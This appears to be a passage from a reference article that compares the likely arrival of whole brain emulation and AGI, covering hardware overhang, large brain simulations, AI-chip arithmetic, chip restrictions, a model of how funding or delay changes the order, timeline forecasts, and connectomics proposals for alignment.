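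Bostrom's next concern is hardware overhang, the spare computing power that a new kind of program could use as soon as it existed. With a large overhang, the program could improve or multiply very quickly. People would have less chance to respond, and would find it harder to limit the AI's access to hardware. However, he thinks a fast transition could also prevent some kinds of conflict, because it makes a single group more likely to end up in control. Finally, cheap hardware gives small projects a better chance, and he expects them to take less care over safety. But if large companies use cheaper chips to train even bigger systems, small projects may stay as far behind as before.

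Grace also reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei. One is that waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom assumes. Bostrom wants more time partly because he thinks the yearly risk from everything other than AI is low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. Amodei's objection draws on an argument known as the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something will probably stop us too. A runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would itself spread through space and be visible. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, would then deserve more weight, and delaying AI would mean living with them for longer.

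This argument is quite speculative. The hard step may be behind us, for instance if life very rarely begins. A reader of Grace's notes also pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space, so the absence of visible space colonisation is weak evidence against that danger.

Amodei also objects that hardware has had unforeseen benefits. It led to personal computers and the internet, which helped people worried about AI find each other and work together. Bostrom replies that existing hardware is probably good enough for most such purposes. Amodei answers that people could have said the same in the 1800s or the 1960s, and would have been wrong. Biologists now use protein-design software that runs on AI chips, which gives his objection some support. Bostrom's list of benefits is therefore likely to be too short, though this doesn't show that the unforeseen benefits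 will outweigh the risks.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology could provide enormously powerful computers, and that the more powerful the computer, the less its users need to understand to build an AI. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error with no understanding. Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why extra computing power would also make it easier to build a safe AI.

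This weakens the case for letting nanotechnology come first to gain time for work on controlling superintelligence. During those extra years, everyone would have computers that make a poorly understood AI much easier to build.

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what happens if software is the bottleneck. If AI needs difficult insights that take decades to find however fast computers are, it would arrive later than a forecast based on hardware suggests. But computers would keep improving in the meantime, so there would be plenty of cheap hardware to run the software when it was ready, and the transition could be more abrupt.

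Two of Bostrom's worries, earlier AI and a larger hardware overhang, therefore partly trade off against each other. Faster chips bring AI forward when hardware is the bottleneck, but less spare computing power is then available when it arrives. If software is the bottleneck instead, faster chips barely change the date but add to that overhang.

A system can also need much more hardware to train than to run. If one copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, 20,000 H100s could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies at once. The same chips might run one emulated person. This supports one reason people give for preferring emulation, that less hardware overhang would make the transition slower.

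### Brain simulations on the largest computers

Several teams have recently run very large brain simulations, whose results help to estimate how much emulation gains from better hardware. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The simulation had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and it divided each neuron into many compartments to follow electrical changes inside the cell. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

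Fugaku was not designed mainly for AI. According to the website of Neulite, the program that simulated the neurons, the team tuned the code to special instructions in Fugaku's processors. The result is good evidence that bigger computers help brain simulation, but not that AI chips do.

Work on GPUs provides better evidence of sharing. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated up to 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). They treated each neuron as a single point and wired the network at random. Thirty-two older GPUs took about 15 seconds to compute one second of activity in a more realistic model of a macaque's visual cortex, which had 4.1 million neurons.

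Golosio and colleagues extrapolated from the growth in memory use to estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of a human cortex, but they did not run a simulation of that size. An emulation would also need to load a real connectome from a file and let connections form and disappear across many GPUs during the simulation, and they left both for later work. NVIDIA reports that Thorsten Hater, a neuroscience researcher at Jülich, plans instead to use JUPITER to simulate individual neurons in much finer detail.

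Other teams have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer built from Arm processors, a design best known from mobile phones. The paper also mentions an earlier simulation with the same number of neurons and about half as many synapses, which ran on 14,012 GPUs at roughly 1/120 of the speed of a living brain.

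Neither is close to an emulation. CerebroSim takes the rough connections between regions from brain scans, but it draws the individual synapses at random and never changes them. This saves memory because the program can recreate each synapse from a random-number formula when a signal arrives, instead of storing it. In a test on part of the brain, the team's methods together cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. This wouldn't work for a particular person's synapses, which hold that person's memories and follow no such formula. Feng and colleagues also left out learning, because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across the whole brain.

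These simulations use only a small part of the arithmetic their machines can do. CerebroSim sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1% of its computers' combined peak of about 2,200 quadrillion. Neurons fire rarely, and each one sends signals to thousands of others scattered through the machine's memory, so processors spend much of their time fetching data. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed may therefore barely speed up a brain simulation.

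AI chips can also help by placing memory next to each processor core. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a square millimetre of cortex on four AI chips from Graphcore. The simulation, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, ran 22.7 times faster than real time, slightly beating the previous record of 20 times, set with custom-built hardware. A good consumer graphics card runs at about four times real time.

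Speed matters most for studying learning, which can take hours or days. At 22.7 times real time, a day of brain activity takes about an hour to compute, while at Fugaku's speed it would take a month. But when Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times real time. Going much faster would require chips with better memory and communication.

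### What one human emulation would need

According to a 2026 estimate, running a human brain emulation would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, costing $20,000–80,000 an hour. The estimate assumes 86 billion neurons with five compartments each, 170 trillion synapses, and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. It also assumes that someone has already scanned the brain and worked out its rules.

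A simple program that updated every synapse at every step would need about 200,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone, and memory traffic would raise this to between 400,000 and a million. Most of that computation would be wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it, which might cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50, even allowing for the inefficiency of doing this on GPUs. Storing many of the numbers with fewer digits would save more.

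After these savings, the limit is the memory needed to hold all the synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and a brain that can learn needs about 3.5 million, so it takes roughly 40,000 chips. The figure of 10,000 assumes that the program can also drop many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has tested in detailed simulations.

The estimated top speed is about five times real time. At ten times, each chip would have ten millionths of a second per step, but calculating the neurons alone would take about eleven. Even five times may be optimistic, because no one has published a test of this simulation method across thousands of chips, and the Graphcore result shows how quickly communication can become a problem.

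Emulation is still within reach of existing hardware. One forecast puts the world's stock of computing hardware at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, and a single emulation would need about 0.05% of that. In May 2026 the Allen Institute suggested that an emulation would need roughly an entire data centre, and warned that even far more computing power could leave gaps in what scientists know about how some neurons behave. Better hardware would make emulations cheaper and more numerous but do little to bring forward the first one, so *e* in the formula for a shared input is probably small.

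### AI chips and high-precision arithmetic

Chip designers are now optimising for AI, which may reduce how much the other paths benefit. Many physical simulations, such as those of climate and fluid flow, store each number in 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors could otherwise build up over millions of steps. AI can use much less precise numbers, often with 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and the circuits for these take up less space on a chip.

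*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) compares two recent NVIDIA AI chips. The B200 can do about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Its successor, the B300, can do 10,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers but only about 1.2 trillion on 64-bit numbers, 97% fewer than the B200, which makes it much worse for work that needs built-in 64-bit arithmetic.

Software can recover some of the loss. The Ozaki scheme builds a precise multiplication out of many rough ones. Similarly, someone who can only multiply two-digit numbers can work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each number in two, doing four small multiplications and adding the results with the right number of zeros. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) explains that with 8-bit arithmetic, the original scheme cuts each number into seven or eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one number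 by every slice of the other would take 49 to 64 rough multiplications. A newer version uses remainders after division and needs only 15 or 16.

Low-precision arithmetic is now so fast that using it to emulate 64-bit arithmetic can be worthwhile. NVIDIA reports that its Rubin chips reach 200 trillion 64-bit operations a second this way, five times the B200's built-in speed. The US government's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, has named this method as its fallback for precise calculations on AI hardware. However, the method speeds up matrix multiplication, and many simulations spend much of their time on other operations.

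Brain simulation loses little from the fall in precision. The estimate for a human emulation assumes 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, and Schöfmann and colleagues got accurate results with 16-bit synapses. But brain simulation cannot make good use of the circuits for multiplying matrices, where AI chips have improved most. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with those circuits and about 130 trillion without them.

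AI and brain emulation rely less and less on the same arithmetic hardware, but both still need more memory. An advance in matrix circuits mainly brings AI sooner, so it widens AI's lead over emulation. Larger or faster memory helps both, though it speeds up emulation only to the extent that computing is the bottleneck.

### Restricting chips

By the same formula, if a restriction on chips delays AI by two years and emulation by half a year, AI's lead shrinks by a year and a half. For someone who wants emulation first, a restriction is therefore a better tool than a general boost to computing. It is also somewhat feasible, because so few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them. Nielsen gives the example of ASML.

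Emulation could withstand a fairly severe restriction on hardware. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 40 million, it could still run about a thousand emulations, and none of those chips would be needed for emulation until the scanning was done. By contrast, losing half its chips would affect an AI company immediately.

Chip specialisation makes it easier to restrict AI specifically. Rules could cover chips with very fast low-precision matrix circuits and exempt other processors. LineShine's human-scale simulation ran without GPUs, so brain researchers might be able to continue their work under such rules. But if scientists use the Ozaki scheme to run their high-precision calculations on AI chips, a restriction on those chips will affect them too.

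Three side effects could shrink or reverse the gain. The first is slower progress on emulation, which uses AI as a tool. If a restriction also delays better software for planning experiments and interpreting brain recordings, emulation might be delayed by another year, and the gain in the example would fall from a year and a half to half a year.

A shortage of chips would also make companies look harder for methods that need fewer of them. Bostrom might welcome some of this, because it favours understanding over brute force. But a brain learns with very little energy, so AI companies would have more reason to use whatever an emulation project published about the brain's learning rules. A chip restriction would therefore strengthen the coupling between emulation and brain-inspired AI, as would a ban on research into new learning methods.

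The third side effect depends on what the rules restrict. If governments limit how companies use chips while factories keep producing them, unused computing power will build up, and AI could advance abruptly when the limits end or somebody breaks them. Limits on production largely avoid this, although factories and their suppliers would take years to recover if governments later lifted them.

Restricting chips can help one preferred order of arrival and harm another. It could work against someone who wants superintelligence before dangerous biotechnology or nanotechnology, because scarce chips may slow AI more than laboratory work. If, hypothetically, the restriction delayed AI by two years and biotechnology by half a year, biotechnology would have an extra year and a half in which to arrive first.

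## Calculating whether a push can change the order

A grant for brain emulation and a restriction on AI chips can serve the same purpose, because the order depends only on the difference between the two arrival dates. A short calculation shows how large either would have to be to change the order. The model below is original to this reference and leaves out much, but it is enough to rule out some plans.

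The unaided gap, *G*, is the number of years by which the wanted technology would trail the unwanted one if nobody pushed and the unwanted one gave it no help on arrival. A push brings the wanted technology forward by *a* years. The pull fraction, *k*, is the number of years by which the unwanted technology comes forward for each of those years, so the push makes it arrive *ka* years sooner. As with a shared input, only the difference affects the order, which flips only if

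*a*(1 − *k*) > *G*

If *k* is 1 or more, the left side is zero or negative and no push works, however large.

Suppose emulation trails AGI by 15 years and *k* is 0.3. A push that brings emulation forward by 5 years also brings AGI forward by 1.5 years. Emulation still arrives 11.5 years after AGI, and people have less time to prepare for AGI. If emulation had trailed by only 2 years, the same push would have made it arrive first, by 1.5 years.

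If the gap is still two years but *k* is 0.8, the five-year push leaves emulation one year behind AGI and makes AGI arrive four years sooner. A funder who watched only the gap would think the push had nearly worked, even though it hastened AGI far more than the push against the 15-year gap did.

The push needed to change the order is *G* divided by 1 − *k*. That is about 21 years for the 15-year gap, just under three years for the two-year gap with the weak pull, and ten years for the two-year gap with the strong pull.

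The size of a push is also limited, because no technology can arrive before today. Suppose AGI is due in 5 years and emulation in 20. If *k* is 0.3, bringing emulation forward by nearly 20 years would bring AGI forward by nearly 6, which is more than the 5 years it has left, so AGI would still arrive first. A push can change the order only if *k* is less than AGI's remaining time divided by emulation's, which is 0.25 here. This threshold falls as AGI gets closer.

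### Slowing the unwanted technology

The same reasoning applies to delay. If a policy delays the unwanted technology by *d* years, and delays the wanted one by *m* years for each of them, the order flips only if

*d*(1 − *m*) > *G*

The chip restriction that delayed AI by two years and emulation by half a year had an *m* of 0.25. When slower AI tools delayed emulation by another year, *m* rose to 0.75. To close a two-year gap, the restriction would have to delay AI by more than 2.7 years if *m* is 0.25 and by more than eight years if *m* is 0.75.

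A delay can shrink the gap by as much as a push, but its side effects are very different. With *m* at 0.3, delaying AGI by five years shrinks a 15-year gap to 11.5 years, exactly as the five-year push did, but AGI arrives five years later instead of a year and a half sooner. If the delay fails to change the order, people at least have more time to prepare. Unlike a push, a delay also has no ceiling, though few governments could keep up a restriction for decades.

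A funder can both speed up emulation and delay AGI. Emulation then arrives first if *a*(1 − *k*) + *d*(1 − *m*) exceeds *G*. In the example with the strong pull, the push alone left emulation a year behind AGI. Delaying AGI by two years as well, with *m* at 0.3, would close another 1.4 years of the gap and put emulation first by about five months. AGI would still arrive two years sooner than with no intervention.

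### When a push stalls

So far the push has always delivered its five years. In practice, a project may publish its circuit models and then run out of money, which helps AGI and leaves emulation where it was. If this happens with probability *s*, and AGI gets the full benefit either way, the push closes the gap on average by

*a*(1 − *s* − *k*)

Suppose the five-year push has an even chance of stalling, with the same two-year gap and a *k* of 0.3. If it succeeds, emulation arrives a year and a half before AGI. If it stalls, AGI still arrives a year and a half sooner, so emulation trails by 3.5 years. On average, the push closes the gap by one year, compared with 3.5 years if success were certain. If the chance of stalling is above 70%, the push widens the gap on average.

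A funder might reasonably care less about the average gap than about the chance that emulation comes first. Suppose getting emulation first would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and each lost year of preparation raises it by one. The push adds 1.5 points of risk whatever happens and removes ten if it puts emulation first, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 15% chance of doing so. With *k* at 0.8 it is never worthwhile, because even a successful push leaves emulation behind.

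*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that most projects stop partway, which implies a high *s*. The small size of the field gives this some independent support, because losing one team or one donor could stall a push. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 work on it or in overlapping areas.

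### Dates for emulation and AGI

Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If they succeed, a mouse brain might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and he would allow ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which could push the human date to the late 2090s. The cost estimate also depends on equipment getting cheaper. At current prices, he extrapolates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

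The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to about one cent, to map a human brain for $1 billion. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the data capacity of neural recording has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but nobody has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

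Other forecasts are later. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. The median dates for a first emulation were 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, so respondents expect a worm emulation at roughly the time Schons hopes for a human one. Only 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists who received the survey responded, so the sample may not be typical. Respondents also gave only about a 40% chance that a successful emulation could, even in theory, be made from the structure of a preserved brain.

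The forecast from Metaculus, an online platform that pools predictions, falls in between. The estimate on its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207.

AGI forecasts vary too, but most are earlier. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

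In its next update, the AI Futures Project compared real progress with its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Another, more cautious forecaster in the group gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would push the dates back. AGI would come some time after the automated coder.

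On Metaculus, the 2026 estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The slow end of the forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel of experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The usual definition requires only that an AI match most people, so it would be met sooner.

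Subtracting these dates gives a rough range for *G*. The rows use Schons's optimistic date, the Metaculus date, the end of Schons's error range, and the neuroscientists' median. A negative *G* means emulation comes first.

| First human emulation | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 18 years | −2 years |
| 2073 | 43 years | 23 years |
| 2098 | 68 years | 48 years |
| 2125 | 95 years | 75 years |

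The smallest gap in the column for 2030 is 18 years, with AGI about four years away and emulation about 22. Speeding up emulation could make it arrive first only if *k* were below 0.18. Even with *k* at 0.1, the push would have to bring emulation forward by more than 20 years, to within about two years of now, and nobody has a plan for that. A push to delay AGI instead would have to hold it back by more than 18 years, even if the delay did not slow emulation.

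The −2 in the table deserves more attention. The 2026 estimate that found almost no overlap between emulation and AGI dates assumed that AGI would arrive within 20 years, and probably within ten. The institute's experts are less sure, and many of their possible dates for AGI fall after the late 2040s, when an optimist could expect emulation. But emulation comes first only if we combine the most hopeful emulation date with a slow AGI forecast based on a strict definition of AGI.

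Forecasters on Metaculus give a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI. On an older question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), they gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first way anyone reaches human-level digital intelligence.

### The wait after AGI

If AGI arrives first, it may help researchers finish an emulation far sooner than they would have alone, which would make the wait for emulation much shorter than *G*. But the length of that wait has no bearing on whether emulation could have come first.

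Suppose AGI is due in 2030 and would allow researchers to complete an emulation in 2031, while without AGI they would need until 2048. A two-year push would move the unaided date from 2048 to 2046, which is still about 16 years after AGI. A funder who hears that emulation is only a year behind AGI could easily think the push would be enough, but the wait is that short only because AGI would already have done much of the work.

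The 2026 estimate puts this wait at a year or more. It assumes that highly capable AI removes every bottleneck except the physical ones, and then adds up what remains:

- Working out how neurons respond and change takes 3 to 12 months, since each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Scanning at least one mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour takes 2 to 4 months.
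- Scanning and reconstructing a human brain takes another 2 to 4 months.

Each step largely depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months. By this estimate, about six months is very optimistic, because it would require everything to work the first time and perhaps $10 billion of equipment.

The human scan shows why intelligence alone would not shorten the wait much further. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each block takes four or five days to process, mostly waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. Finishing in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and finishing in three months would take roughly four times as many. The scan also destroys the brain, so if the team later discovers that it failed to record an important molecule, it cannot scan that brain again. This is a good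 reason to spend longer on mice or monkeys first.

Scanning a living brain might avoid some of this, but current methods either are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep. According to the estimate, even a superintelligence probably couldn't get round the problem, because it would have to extract a few million gigabytes of information from a living brain without damaging it. That judgement could be wrong, since nobody has tried to build such technology.

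The wait could also be much longer than a year. The AI that removes all the non-physical bottlenecks may be much more advanced than the first AGI, and Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence. Somebody would also have to be willing to pay for an emulation when cheaper AI could do nearly all the same work. This may partly explain why Metaculus forecasters give only a 4.5% chance of mind uploading within five years after AGI. In late 2025, their forecast on that question was 1%.

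If emulation will come a year after AGI because of AGI's help, then delaying AGI from 2030 to 2035 also delays emulation from 2031 to 2036. Someone who wants emulation soon and doesn't care about the order gets it five years later. The delay helps someone who wants emulation first only if it eventually pushes AGI past the date when emulation would arrive without AGI's help.

### What $100 million might buy

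A push that cannot change the order might still be useful if it shortens the wait. The 2026 estimate of this benefit is that a $100 million investment in emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the $100 million would reduce the risk by 0.03 basis points, or about three in a million.

The calculation starts by estimating how much time the $100 million would save. If AGI is ten years away, all the world's emulation research before then might shorten the wait by two months. The $100 million would be about 15% of the spending on that research, so its share of the time saved is 0.3 months. The estimate is similar if AGI is three or five years away and falls to 0.1 months if it is twenty years away. With more time, the field can achieve more, but any one grant is a smaller part of the total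 spending.

Arriving nine days sooner matters only if something would have gone wrong in those nine days. The estimate imagines a worldwide moratorium on AI development that gives emulation time to be useful. If the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months, and the grant saves Δ months, then the chance that the grant makes the difference is about

*h* × Δ × e⁻ʰᵀ

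A very stable moratorium would last until emulation arrived anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse long before then. The chance is highest when *h* equals 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, that maximum is 0.9%. The estimate uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be that favorable.

The remaining inputs are guesses about the world. Emulations have a 10% chance of being useful in a way that nothing cheaper could match. If they are, there is a 10% chance that international politics permits a moratorium. If both hold, having emulations before the moratorium collapses cuts existential risk by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. Multiplying everything gives

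0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

Because the inputs are multiplied together, the most disputable ones affect the result most. Changing the date of AGI changes the result by a factor of about three at most. The two 10% guesses could each be off by far more, and no data constrain them. Raising both to 30% would multiply the result by nine, to 2.7 basis points per billion dollars, and lowering both to 3% would divide it by about eleven.

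The estimated return also falls as the investment grows, from 1.5 basis points per billion for the first $10 million to 0.05 for $1 billion, because spending a hundred times as much saves only a little over three times as many days. On these figures, a small grant might be competitive with other ways of reducing risk, but a large programme would be a poor use of money.

The calculation also leaves out that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 0.002 years. If losing a year of preparation raises existential risk by one percentage point, losing 0.002 years raises it by 0.2 basis points, almost seven times the grant's benefit of 0.03 basis points. The grant would do more good than harm only if losing a year of preparation raised the risk by less than about 0.15 percentage points, and many people who worry about AGI would put the figure higher. Neither number is solid enough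 to show that the grant is harmful, but the effect on AGI's timing is too large relative to the benefit to ignore.

### Uncertain dates and an unmeasured pull

The model treats *G* as a known number, but estimates of it differ by decades, so a push has only some chance of flipping the order. Suppose *G* is equally likely to be anything from zero to 40 years. The five-year push with *k* at 0.3 closes 3.5 years of the gap, so it flips the order about 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, it brings AGI forward without changing the order. With the earlier values of ten points for having emulation first and one point for each lost year, the push gains about 0.9 points on average and loses 1.5. If *G* were equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, the average gain would be 3.5 points with the same loss, and the push would be worthwhile.

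The dates are also correlated, which makes it risky to subtract one group's forecast from another's. If AGI takes until 2050, the AI tools that trace neurons and plan experiments will probably have improved more slowly too, so emulation is less likely to arrive in the late 2040s. The most encouraging number in the table may therefore depend on a quite unlikely combination of dates.

What counts as arrival also matters. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains rather than reproduce any particular person. If people want emulation first in order to copy somebody trustworthy, the relevant gap is longer than his dates imply.

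*k* is not constant either. It will probably rise when a push moves from microscopes to the brain's learning rules. If present AI methods stall, *G* will be small, but *k* will be higher. A funder should therefore not combine the small *k* of a world where AI is advancing quickly with the small *G* of a world where it isn't.

No one has measured *k* for emulation, and one set of estimates can yield very different values. According to the 2026 analysis, $1 billion is naively equivalent to a decade or more of progress in the field. At just under a day per $100 million, that sum would bring AGI forward by about eight days, which makes *k* about 0.002. The earlier figure of roughly a tenth compares the effect on AGI with the days saved after AGI arrives, so it may not apply to the unaided date. The decade is probably an overestimate, since a field of a few hundred people would need years to hire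 staff and build laboratories before it could spend the money well.

The value of knowing *k* depends on *G*. If emulation trails by 18 years, a five-year push fails even if *k* is zero, and knowing *k* better would only help estimate how much harm the attempt does. If emulation trails by two years, the same push succeeds only if *k* is below 0.6, so a funder would need to know *k* quite well before deciding.

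## Advancing the wanted technology without the unwanted one

A funder who cannot measure *k* may still be able to lower it. Suppose emulation is due two years after AGI and funding brings it forward by five years. A *k* of 0.8 would still leave emulation a year behind AGI, while a *k* of 0.5 would put it six months ahead. People have suggested four ways to lower *k*: funding only the branch of research that helps the unwanted technology least, copying the brain without learning how it works, keeping the results secret, or withholding data and tools from people who might misuse them.

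### Funding only connectomics

Some people who worry about AGI still want connectomics to go faster. They think the cortex and a few other large parts of the brain run general-purpose learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce innate drives, including hunger and the social instincts behind kindness. An engineer who copied the learning algorithms but not the drives might build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. These supporters of connectomics therefore want neuroscientists to work out the drives first and the cortex much later.

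They think a wiring map would favour that order because it reveals little about how the cortex learns. When a company trains an AI system, a fairly short learning rule repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters. Somebody who obtained the finished parameters could run the system but would struggle to work out the rule from them. A map of an adult's cortex has the same limitation, since it shows the connections that years of learning have produced. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) imagines an emulation built by people who understood the brain. It would have readable learning algorithms, plus "giant illegible databases of numbers" that hold one person's experiences, beliefs and desires. A wiring map of the cortex mostly supplies the databases, so it would give its owners little help in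 working out the algorithms.

In the hypothalamus, by contrast, much of the wiring is innate, so a map would show a good part of the design itself. Neuroscientists now carefully characterise about ten of the relevant cell groups a year. If there are a few thousand, characterising them all at that rate would take centuries. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not show which one is responsible for compassion.

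Supporters also argue that some company will eventually work out how learning works anyway, because building AGI requires it. But companies can build AGI without understanding human kindness, so that research may never happen unless somebody deliberately funds it.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a programme of this kind, asking the American government for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social behaviour: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps would show which circuits the animals share and which differ. About $50 million would buy equipment, and the rest would pay to run it. The first complete map would be ready by the end of the second year, and in the fourth year the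 programme would invite alignment researchers to search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour.

The schedule looks optimistic. E11 Bio hopes to map a single mouse brain in five years for $100 million. Marblestone and Payne expect the price to fall closer to $30 million, and further for later brains because the same machines can be reused. Both have a stake in the answer, since one runs E11 Bio and the other co-founded the organisation it came from.

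The plan also weakens the argument for treating connectomics as a separate field. The maps would cover the cortex as well as the deep regions, and anyone could use them. The plan's stated benefits include a wiring template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips and students trained in brain-inspired AI engineering, who could take knowledge from the maps to AI companies.

In 2026, supporters of connectomics and critics of emulation research argued over whether the case against it also applies to brain mapping. The supporters largely accept that case for projects that aim at a complete emulation. The critics accept that mapping alone would not produce one, but they are much less sure which kind of research produces the dangerous knowledge.

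Critics and supporters differ more over the benefits. Critics suspect that studying the drives is safe partly because it avoids the central question of how intelligence works. They expect this research to miss problems that depend on the answer, such as whether an AI will keep its values when it modifies itself. Supporters think the critics ask too much. Each human generation hands power to the next without knowing what it will do, and an AI with a disposition as good as the next generation's might be enough. Critics reply that we can trust the next generation because its members are human, and that this reason doesn't apply to a mind built from scratch.

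They also disagree about how much time is worth giving up. One deliberately rough estimate is that connectomics would shorten a 30-year pause on AGI by two years and raise the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 percentage points. If each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, the added risk would be twenty times the benefit. But two years is a lot for one mapping project to take off the pause. At the earlier estimate of just under a day per $100 million, a $150 million project would bring AGI forward by about a day and add roughly 0.003 points of risk. The same benefit would then be more than thirty times the added risk. The result therefore depends largely on whether mapping brings AGI forward by days or by years, which nobody has measured.

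The benefits could also come too late. Supporters talk of a basic human connectome in 2040 or 2050, which would then take years to interpret, so the work would help most if present AI methods stall. Maps of mouse and vole brains could arrive much sooner, but at least one supporter doubts that even chimpanzees' social drives are close enough to ours.

### Copying without understanding

A project might also try to emulate a brain without extracting any principles from it. The team would measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, record how the neurons connect, and run the resulting model. The economist Robin Hanson, whose argument Byrnes reproduces, expects this to work because the brain's main job is processing signals. He argues that natural selection would have favored keeping the parts that carry signals isolated from the rest of a cell's chemistry, so builders should be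 able to copy those parts and ignore the rest. Engineers have already made useful artificial ears and eyes this way. Hanson says scientists could need up to a thousand years to learn enough about brain cells.

If it worked, the result could be a program that nobody can read and that only behaves like one particular person. Byrnes thinks this would be very safe. Many fast copies of a kind and clever person could take their time working out how to build a safe AGI. An AI company could not easily enlarge the program's cortex or replace its drives with a desire to maximise the share price, because most changes would break the program.

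But he does not believe anyone can build such a program. When a simulation misbehaves, its builders have to work out which missing detail is to blame, and that is very hard if they don't know what each part is for. For example, certain neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes while a mother suckles her young. This behaviour is easy to describe, and researchers knew they were trying to reproduce it, but they still needed decades to do so from the properties of the individual cells, partly because the cells send signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive them.

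Timing can also mislead experimenters. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new learns to avoid it, apparently because the taste sets off chemical changes in certain neurons that last between three and eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data. Even small circuits can be hard to understand. Biologists have mapped all the connections among the thirty or so neurons that control a lobster's stomach, but after decades of work they still cannot fully explain how the circuit functions.

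Copying the brain is a shortcut only if the brain has far fewer kinds of components than kinds of circuits. Byrnes suspects the two numbers are similar, in which case a team trying to copy the brain has about as much to study as a team trying to understand it.

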